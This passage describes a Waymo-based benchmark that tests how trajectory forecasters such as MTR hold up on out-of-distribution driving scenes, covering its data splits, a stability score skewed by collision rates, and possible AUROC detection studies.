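Navarro and colleagues make the choice explicit by dividing the same Waymo scenes in several ways. Besides dividing them by background road users, they separately hold out the 15% of scenes with the most safety-relevant interactions around the self-driving car. For another division, they turn each road map into a graph, group similar graphs, and hold out the most distinctive groups. These groups can include simple roads, such as a fast, straight road with few crossings, so an OOD scene need not be difficult.

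Each forecaster also gets a stability score, which compares its errors with those of the same model trained and tested on a random split. A score of 1 means no overall loss. MTR scored 0.99 on the split by background road users, even though the endpoint error of its nearest path was 21% higher on the held-out scenes. The score averages five measures and would be 0.93 without the collision rate, which fell by 39%, probably because the test deletes the background road users and leaves fewer to collide with.

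The benchmark measures accuracy, not detection. But it includes scenes already sorted into familiar and unfamiliar, and two forecasters that are normally trained with a WTA loss. Researchers could compute the AUROC of the forecasters' scores, path spread or feature density without collecting new driving data.
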